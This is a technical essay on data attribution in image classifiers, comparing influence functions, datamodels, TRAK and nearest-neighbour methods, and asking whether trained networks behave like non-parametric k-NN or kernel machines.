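Influence functions estimate what retraining would do without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep networks in 2017. The method imagines giving one training example z slightly more weight in the training loss, and estimates how the loss on a test example would change:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

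∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the network's parameters. H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe its curvature. Together, H⁻¹ and ∇L(z) give how the parameters would move if z had more weight, and ∇L(z_test) converts that movement into a change in the test loss. z is helpful if I is negative, because extra weight on z then lowers the test loss, and harmful if I is positive. Removing one of n training examples takes away a weight of 1/n, so it should change the test loss by about −I/n.

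A model with a single parameter θ shows how good the estimate is. Let the loss on an example z be (θ − z)²/2 and the training examples be 1, 2 and 6. Training gives θ = 3, the mean of the training examples, and H is 1. The loss on a test example of 5 is 2.

| Example removed | Influence | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1.33 | −1.50 |
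| 2 | +2 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 6 | −6 | +2.00 | +4.13 |

The signs and the order are right, but the estimate for the most helpful example is only half the true change, because removing a third of the data is a large step for a method based on infinitesimal changes. For deep networks, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) also point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that the derivation assumes fully converged parameters, which is unrealistic in practice, and that the Hessian of a modern network is too large to compute and invert.

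### Are the most helpful examples also the nearest?

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, who also wrote the 2018 paper, used influence functions to look for a link between a test image's nearest neighbours and the training images that most affect the network's prediction. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. For each test image, they found the training images with the most helpful and most harmful influence scores, then recorded each one's distance from the test image in the embedding space and its rank among the test image's neighbours.

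The most helpful training images tended to be close to ordinary images but were much further from adversarially altered ones. In an illustration for a single CIFAR-10 image, the 25 nearest and the 25 most helpful training images occupy the same region for the original image but separate regions for its altered version.

The difference is reliable enough to detect altered images. Cohen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the distances and ranks, and measured its success by AUC, which is the chance that a random altered image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. For one of the six types of alteration they tested on CIFAR-10, single features gave these results:

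| Feature used by the detector | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Distance to the most helpful images | 99.79 |
| Neighbour rank of the most helpful images | 98.27 |
| Distance to the most harmful images | 82.11 |
| Neighbour rank of the most harmful images | 66.14 |

The full detector, which used every layer, scored between 95% and almost 100% on CIFAR-10 for all six types, and between 75% and almost 100% on CIFAR-100. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues built a detector from Deep k-NN's scores. It did very poorly with all the layers, so they restricted it to the embedding, where it scored 85% to 97% on CIFAR-10. The early layers of a network trained on photographs group images by class only weakly, which may be why checking them helped so little.

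The detector works, but this is weak evidence that predictions depend on neighbours. In this study, embedding distance correlated with an approximation of the effect of retraining, but nobody removed a training image and retrained the network.

Part of the correlation is also built into the formula. Consider only the weights of the softmax head. If q holds the predicted probabilities, y the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest) and z the embedding, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (q − y)zᵀ. For a training image and a test image, marked with a prime, the dot product of their gradients is

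[(q − y) · (q′ − y′)] × (z · z′)

The first factor is usually positive for two images of the same class and negative or close to zero for images of different classes. The second is the similarity of the two embeddings. A training image therefore gets a helpful score largely because it has the same label and a similar embedding, leaving aside the Hessian, which reweights the directions. This would also be true of a network that classified images by comparing their embeddings with class centres.

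The first factor also depends on how well the network has fitted the training image. Suppose there are two classes and the test image is a frog. A training frog that the network gives a probability of 0.8 of being a frog then counts for 20 times as much as an equally similar one that it gives 0.99. This may be why outliers and mislabelled examples often rank as the most influential, which Tailor and colleagues also discuss.

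A useful control would have been the distance to random training images of the same class. Where classes form tight clusters, any training image of a frog is close to a typical test image of one, whether it is helpful or not. Cohen and colleagues discarded every image that the network misclassified, so their results don't cover the shared mistakes that made the original match between networks and k-NN striking. To save time, they also computed the influence on test images for only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

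### Removing training images and retraining

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) reduced the need for such approximations by training 300,000 small residual networks (ResNet-9), each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

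They then fitted a linear model for each test image, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training images present in the set S:

margin(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ_{i in S} θ_i

The weight θ_i estimates how much training image i adds to the margin. If a test image has a margin of 3 and its most important training images have weights of 0.02 each, removing 150 of them should bring the margin to zero. On new random halves of the training set, the margins predicted by adding the weights had a correlation above 0.99 with the real margins, averaged over many networks.

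For each of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest datamodel weights, in groups of 10 to 1,280, and trained 20 new networks without each group. From the results they estimated how many removals would bring the average margin down to zero, and added 20% to be safe. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough, and for 20% of them, fewer than 40 sufficed. A final round of retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the test images. A better search might find even smaller groups. Some of the most fragile images may have needed no removals, since these networks misclassify about 7% of test images anyway.

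Predictions therefore depend on small, specific groups of training images, and 250 images are only 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. But k-NN on a fixed set of embeddings would respond differently to deletions. Suppose all 5,000 training frogs are closer to a test frog than any other training image is. With k = 30, other frogs would replace any that were deleted, and "frog" would lose the vote only after at least 4,986 deletions. Relabelling would require far fewer changes, because switching 16 of the 30 nearest frogs to "truck" is enough.

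| Change to the training set | k-NN with k = 30, fixed embeddings, tight clusters | Retrained networks, half of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Remove chosen images | At least 4,986 | 250 or fewer |
| Mislabel chosen images | 16 | About 35 |

The k-NN figure for mislabelling depends on k (with k = 150 it would be 76), so its closeness to the network's 35 is weak evidence that the two classify alike. The gap for removals is stronger evidence that they differ. k-NN on CIFAR-10 embeddings is about as accurate with 1,000 neighbours as with one, so most test images probably have many more than 250 neighbours of their predicted class. Removing 250 images probably changes a retrained network's prediction because the network learns a different embedding without them. A k-NN vote in the original embedding doesn't account for this change.

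### Does the network's own embedding find the important images?

Ilyas and colleagues also tried simpler baselines for choosing which images to remove. One chose the training images nearest to the test image in the penultimate layer of a trained ResNet-9. Others used influence functions or TracIn, which adds up the similarity of two examples' gradients over training. Causing misclassification for 20% of test images required removing more than 600 images with the best baseline, but fewer than 40 with the datamodels. Among the baselines, TracIn changed the margin most, followed by embedding distance. Averaging the distance rankings of 1,000 networks made no noticeable difference, so the weakness of embedding distance does not come from chance variation in a single training run.

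Neural collapse may be the reason, since it removes the differences between images of one class. Ilyas and colleagues found that ten directions account for at least 90% of the variation in a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 embeddings, close to the nine that complete collapse would leave. The datamodel weights vary along many more directions, and 500 of them account for only about half of the variation. On satellite photographs, the weights were also consistently better than embedding distance at finding pairs of training and test images taken at nearly the same place.

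Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, had much more success with neighbours, but they looked for them in another network's embedding space. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with MoCo, a self-supervised method. For each test image, they considered only training images of its class and ranked them with an exemplar SVM, a linear SVM trained to separate the test image from those training images. The training images closest to the test image's side of the boundary count as the most similar. This ranking emphasises whatever makes the test image unusual for its class.

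They removed up to 1,280 of the top-ranked images, trained ordinary ResNet-9 classifiers on the rest, and checked whether the classifiers now misclassified the test image. They compared their method with smaller versions of the datamodels and with the gradient-based method from *TRAK* (2023), which reports running 100 to 1,000 times as fast as comparably effective methods. The table shows the share of 100 test images that became misclassified.

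| How the removed images were chosen | Networks needed to choose them | Fewer than 500 removed | Up to 1,280 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in MoCo space | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

Datamodels fitted with all 300,000 networks were still better than nearest neighbours for choosing which training examples to remove. The two methods were almost level for choosing which examples to mislabel. Changing fewer than 30 labels was enough to change the prediction for 47% of test images using neighbours and 50% using datamodels.

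The result also held on ImageNet, where removing fewer than 130 training images changed the outcome for 16 of 30 test images. Singla and colleagues trained only one network per removal there, so some of those changes may be chance differences between runs. Removing the same neighbours also changed outcomes when the retrained classifier was a MobileNetV2 instead of a ResNet-9. The method uses no information about the classifier, so it must be detecting a dependence on visually similar images that different architectures share.

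Singla and colleagues tested each of their choices separately. With the same ResNet-9 design and Euclidean distance, MoCo features identified smaller groups than features learned with labels. Searching all classes instead of only the test image's own class made the results worse. Similarity between images of the same class evidently matters, but the classifier's own embedding measures it poorly.

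Neighbours are much less useful for predicting the effect of removing random images. Across random subsets of the training set, an adapted version of the method had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the actual margins, compared with 0.56 for the full datamodels. Visual similarity can identify a group of images whose removal harms the prediction, but it is a poor guide to how the rest of the training set contributes.

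Tailor and colleagues followed the same removal procedure, including the restriction to one class, but their neighbour baseline uses the trained classifier's own penultimate layer.

| Study | Features used to find neighbours | Similarity measure | Candidate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Classifier's penultimate layer | Euclidean distance | No class restriction |
| Singla and colleagues | Separate network trained without labels | Exemplar SVM | Same class |
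| Tailor and colleagues | Classifier's penultimate layer | Cosine similarity | Same class |

Their own methods score a group of training images by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test image without that group, with the uncertainty estimated from gradients. On CIFAR-10 these methods caused the most misclassifications at every group size. TRAK was close behind, and the classifier's own neighbours were further back. So the class restriction alone does not make up for the weakness that Ilyas and colleagues found. Singla and colleagues' approach stood apart mainly because of its feature space.

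### When neighbours do identify the cause

Neighbours in the classifier's own embedding space did far better in another experiment by Tailor and colleagues. The researchers planted 50 training images per class known to cause a particular mistake, then tested the trained network on images that triggered it. A good attribution method should list the planted images first.

| Method | Share of planted images among its top 50 |
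|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
| Neighbours in the classifier's embedding | 98.5% |
| Best method of Tailor and colleagues | 100% |

The nearest neighbour was a planted image every time. Random choice found about 1% of them, which suggests each search covered roughly 5,000 images, or one class. The planted images were also unlike anything else in the training set, so the network had to learn a distinctive feature to fit them, and any test image with that feature would be embedded near them. An ordinary photograph of a frog shares its features with thousands of training frogs, so its position in the embedding space gives little indication of which of them influenced the prediction.

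TRAK and influence functions did no better than chance, or only a little better, at finding the planted images, although TRAK was among the best methods for choosing images to remove. So a method can be good at finding images whose removal changes a prediction but still miss the known cause of a mistake. Removal tests also favour images that nothing else in the training set can replace. If two groups of frog images in the training set were each enough to support a prediction, removing only one group would not change it, even though both contributed.

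Researchers can also train an embedding space so that an image's nearest neighbours are highly influential training images. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, did this by training the space to reproduce the rankings of a slow attribution method, so that a quick neighbour search could replace it. A classifier's embedding isn't trained this way. Cross-entropy trains it to separate the classes, which it can do without recording which training images shaped a particular prediction.

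## Is a trained network a non-parametric model?

Cohen and colleagues conclude from the high agreement rates that a deep network resembles "the non-parametric k-NN model". If the two are alike in more than their predictions, a network should also have the properties that distinguish non-parametric models from parametric ones.

A parametric model has a fixed number of parameters, chosen before training. Once training has set their values, the model no longer needs the data. For example, fitting a straight line to points in the plane gives a slope and an intercept, whether there are ten points or ten million. A non-parametric model keeps its training data or grows with it. Despite the name, it can have many parameters, with no fixed limit on their number.

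Whether a method is parametric depends on how it responds to more data, which can depend on what the researcher holds constant. A Wide-ResNet 28-10 is parametric because its size is the same for any dataset. But a researcher who picks a wider network whenever the dataset grows follows a non-parametric procedure. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) cites several theoretical works that study networks as a form of non-parametric regression. The 2018 experiments kept each network's size fixed, so any non-parametric behaviour there would have to come from something other than a change in network size.

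### Storage and growth

The Wide-ResNet's stored CIFAR-10 embeddings contain 32 million numbers, nearly as many as the network's 36.5 million parameters. k-NN must store these embeddings in addition to the network, because it still needs all of the network except the small softmax head to embed each new image.

| Classifier | Millions of numbers kept, 50,000 training images | With 100,000 training images |
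|---|---|---|
| Network with softmax head | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Network with ten class centres | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Network with k-NN on embeddings | 68.5 | 100.5 |
| The same, with PCA to 64 dimensions | 39.7 | 42.9 |
| k-NN on raw pixels | 153.6 | 307.2 |

The network alone therefore fails the first two tests of a non-parametric model, since it does not store its training data or grow with it. The network combined with its stored embeddings is a hybrid, because the set of embeddings grows with the data but the network, which determines which images count as neighbours, does not.

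Growth also affects how much a classifier can memorise, since k-NN with k = 1 can memorise any number of labels while a network of fixed size cannot. If each of the Wide-ResNet's parameters takes 32 bits, the network can be in at most 2 to the power of 1.17 billion states. There are 10ⁿ ways to label n images with ten classes, so the network cannot fit every labelling of more than about 350 million images. The practical limit may be much lower, but it is evidently above the 50,000 randomly labelled images of CIFAR-10. On a dataset that small, a large network can seem as flexible as a non-parametric model.

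### Adding and deleting examples

A k-NN classifier changes as soon as someone edits its stored data. If 100 labelled photographs of foxes are added to a k-NN classifier for CIFAR-10, it can predict "fox" without any training. A softmax head trained on CIFAR-10 has no output for foxes, so it would need a new row of weights. Deleting training data also changes the network only if it is retrained.

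Here too, the hybrid is only partly non-parametric. The new fox examples count in the vote, but the frozen network still embeds them using features it learned for the original ten classes. If it embeds foxes among the dogs, storing more foxes has limited benefit. k-NN language models also combine a fixed network with a collection of stored passages that anyone can extend.

### Does a network average over its training examples?

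k-NN predicts by local averaging, because its vote shares are averages over the neighbours' labels. A softmax head has no training labels to average. But Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that a trained network's output is nonetheless a weighted sum over its training examples. This is the best theoretical argument for reading a network as a non-parametric model.

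A kernel machine predicts by comparing a query x with every training example:

f(x) = b + Σ_n a_n K(x, x_n)

The coefficients a_n and the offset b are constants. Domingos uses the neural tangent kernel as the kernel K. In a finite network, this kernel changes during training, so it needs a time index, K_t.

At each moment of training, every example moves the parameters along its own gradient. The effect on the output for x depends on how well that gradient lines up with the gradient for x, which is what K_t measures. Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives

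f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/N) Σ_n ∫ ℓ′_n(t) K_t(x, x_n) dt

Here f_0 is the untrained network, f_T is the trained network, N is the number of training examples, and ℓ′_n(t) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′_n(t) is the output minus the label.

A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, illustrates what the formula implies. The model starts at w = 0 and is trained with this loss on two examples, an input of 1 with label 1 and an input of 2 with label 2, until it reaches w = 1. Evaluating the integrals shows that the first example contributes 0.2x to the prediction and the second contributes 0.8x. For a query of 1, the training example at that point therefore supplies only 0.2 of the output, while the more distant one supplies 0.8.

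This model is parametric because it stores a single number, yet the formula still expresses its prediction as a sum over training examples. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that the formula is exact for linear regression even with finite training steps. So having such a formula doesn't make a model non-parametric. The sum describes how training produced the weights, and the finished model needs only the weights. Domingos himself points out that the network's storage does not grow with the number of examples.

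#### Coefficients that depend on the query

Domingos puts the integral in the form of a kernel machine by multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel, which is K_t integrated over training. The resulting coefficients a_n depend on the query x, as he acknowledges. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret, and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) also describes it as a drawback of the rewriting. If the coefficients are unrestricted, almost any function can be written in this form. Setting a_n(x) = f(x) / (N K(x, x_n)) and b = 0 reproduces any f, as long as none of the kernel values is zero.

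Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, define a kernel machine more strictly, with coefficients and an offset that do not depend on the query. They prove that a classifier trained with cross-entropy can still meet this definition. They treat the logarithms of the softmax probabilities as the network's outputs, which makes the derivative of the loss constant throughout training, and start the final layer at zero so that the untrained network gives the same output for every image. Their kernel must also treat training and query points differently.

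The 2020 theorem assumes infinitely small training steps. Bell and colleagues found that the steps used in practice cause substantial errors, and corrected for them by averaging the query's gradient over many points within each step. For a small network trained on three classes of artificial data, the corrected kernel matched the outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the match was poor with one point per step but accurate with 200.

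So the equivalence can be exact, but using it requires the training data and the network's weights at every training step, whereas the ordinary network needs only its final weights. For the Wide-ResNet, with 36.5 million parameters and 50,000 training steps, the weights from every step would come to about 1.8 trillion numbers, or 7.3 terabytes at 32 bits each.

Guo and colleagues extend the result to the random batches and optimisers that people use in practice, including Adam, but only for the network's expected output and with an error proportional to the learning rate. They describe a network that stores information about examples in its parameters during training and later retrieves it by learned similarity, which is close to the neighbour search that Cohen and colleagues proposed. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks such as the Wide-ResNet.

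#### Are the important examples nearby?

Even an exact kernel machine resembles k-NN only if its kernel gives most of the weight to a few nearby examples, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on a circle from points inside a smaller disc. The 100 training points most similar to a query under the tangent kernel were much like its 100 nearest neighbours in the plane. In a second task, each input was a row of 64 positions with two marked, and the network was trained to classify whether the middle position lay between the marks. Ordinary distance doesn't help with this task, because two rows at the same distance from a query can have different labels. The network learned the task perfectly, and rows were most similar under the kernel when they shared exactly one mark. Beyond that, Courtois and colleagues found it very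 hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes.

Bell and colleagues found that kernel values did not track distance from the query. On a two-dimensional problem, the values increased in most directions away from the training data, the opposite of what local averaging would produce. Some points near the class boundaries contributed more than others in their class. Bell and colleagues conclude that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation, built from a wide range of examples.

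These kernels compare gradients over all the weights, whereas the 2018 k-NN compared only embeddings, so neither experiment directly tests the neighbour claim. But they show that a sum over all the training examples can differ greatly from a vote among the nearest 30.

The kernel also depends on the data. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a related kernel, which accumulates along the path the weights take during training, and notes that the training set helps determine that path. Adding one example can therefore change the similarity between all the others. In an ordinary kernel machine, as in k-NN on pixels, the similarity between two examples doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. Networks come close to this only when they are extremely wide, and the infinite-depth theorem relies on that limit.

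### Does the match mean that networks can reach the Bayes error?

Non-parametric methods have mathematical guarantees that would be useful if they also held for networks. In the second version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues suggested that the match with k-NN means networks may be able to reach the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. This error can be above zero because some images are ambiguous. If 5% of a set of identical blurry images show dogs and the rest show cats, even the best possible classifier gets 5% of them wrong.

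The suggestion relies on the theorem of Cover and Hart. Let R* be the Bayes error, C the number of classes, and R₁ the error of k-NN with k = 1 as the training set grows without limit. Then

R* ≤ R₁ ≤ R* (2 − C R* / (C − 1))

For ten classes and a Bayes error of 0.05, the upper bound is 0.05 × (2 − 0.056), or about 0.097.

The upper bound is close to twice the Bayes error because either the query's label or its neighbour's label can be unusual. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically at the same point as the query, so the two labels are independent draws from the same class probabilities. If one class has a probability of 0.95 everywhere and the other nine share the remaining 0.05 equally, the labels match with probability 0.95² + 9 × 0.0056², or about 0.903, so the error is about 0.097. The error can also be as low as the Bayes error of 0.05. This happens, for instance,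 if 5.6% of images are equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes and the rest are unambiguous, because no method can beat guessing on the ambiguous images.

Even under ideal conditions, then, the theorem does not guarantee that the classifier reaches the Bayes error. k-NN can approach the Bayes error as the training set grows, but only if k also grows without bound while shrinking towards zero as a fraction of the training set.

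On CIFAR-10, the network and k-NN disagree on so few test images that any guarantee for k-NN would nearly apply to the network too. But the theorem doesn't cover k-NN on these embeddings.

On CIFAR-10, k-NN's error with k = 1 was about 4.8%, so the bound would put the Bayes error between 2.4% and 4.8%. But a linear probe on DINOv3 has an error of only 0.4%. The Bayes error depends on the images and their labels, not on any training set, so it can't be much above 0.4%. The Wide-ResNet matched k-NN almost perfectly while making about twelve times as many mistakes as the DINOv3 probe.

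The bound fails partly because the training set is finite, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks need so much data.

A more basic reason is that the theorem requires a measure of distance chosen independently of the training labels. The network used those labels to arrange its training embeddings, so a training image and a new image at the same point no longer have labels drawn from the same probabilities. For example, if labels are assigned at random from ten equally likely classes, the Bayes error is 0.9. Yet after a network has memorised such labels, k-NN on its embeddings makes almost no mistakes on the training set, even when each image is excluded from its own vote count.

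A researcher could fix this by freezing the network and storing the embeddings of new labelled images not used in training. With enough of them, the bound would hold, but only for classifiers that take the embedding, not the image, as input. If the network maps some cat and dog photographs to the same point, no rule can separate them using their embeddings, even if the photographs are easy to tell apart. The Bayes error for embeddings can therefore be higher than the Bayes error for images.

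The abstract of the later version no longer mentions the Bayes error.

### Explaining a prediction with similar cases

The non-parametric reading also has a practical use in explaining predictions. A user cannot learn why a network labelled a digit "0" from a list of its 36.5 million parameters, but might from a few similar training images. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, call the combination of a network and a retrieval method a twin system. The network makes the prediction, and a separate k-NN system, working on the same dataset, uses information from the network to find similar cases that explain the prediction.

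*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts a farm will grow 23 tons of grass next week. When the farmer asks why, its twin retrieves a week two years earlier with similar weather and fertiliser use, when the farm grew 22.5 tons.

Before comparing embeddings, twin systems usually multiply each number in the embedding by its weight for the predicted class, which gives that feature's contribution to the class's logit. For example, if the query's embedding is (1, 1) and the weights for the predicted class, "frog", are 3 and 0.1, the two features contribute 3 and 0.1 to the frog logit.

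| Training image | Embedding | Distance between embeddings | Contributions to "frog" | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | | (3, 0.1) | |
| First image | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.1) | 1.5 |
| Second image | (1, 3) | 2 | (3, 0.3) | 0.2 |

Ordinary k-NN would retrieve the first image, but the twin retrieves the second, because the feature on which that image differs from the query hardly affects the score for "frog".

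Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared several ways of weighting features and found that weighting by contributions worked best. On benchmark datasets, the retrieved cases could match the network's predictions. For convolutional networks trained on images, however, they give only qualitative evidence that the cases explain the predictions.

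Keane and colleagues take the match between the twin's predictions and the network's as credible evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision process. But some of this match follows from the method, because the contributions add up to the class's logit, apart from the offset, so two images with similar contributions must have similar scores for that class. A twin could therefore match the network's predictions even if the retrieved images had no particular influence on them. Removing the retrieved images and retraining would be a more direct test, and in such experiments, neighbours in a classifier's own embedding space have often been a poor guide to which training images influence a prediction.

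The cases can still be informative. Keane and Kenny describe a network that mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0. The nearest training images were labelled "0" but looked like 6s, which makes the mistake understandable and identifies training images worth checking. Retrieval alone can't show whether those images caused the mistake.

There is little evidence about how such explanations affect people. Keane and Kenny report that fewer than 1% of papers on case-based explanation included a controlled user study. Keane and colleagues describe one study in which people who saw similar cases viewed individual mistakes more favourably but viewed the model no less negatively. The more favourable view of mistakes could be a drawback if the cases make a mistake look reasonable but did not cause it.

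Another option is to use the network only to compute embeddings and let k-NN make the prediction. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) does not count such systems as twins, because the retrieval method makes the prediction instead of explaining one. The advantage is that the retrieved images determine the label by voting. With the Wide-ResNet, the switch would change only 29 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test predictions. A user could check every vote, but would still not know why the network placed the photograph near those 30 images.
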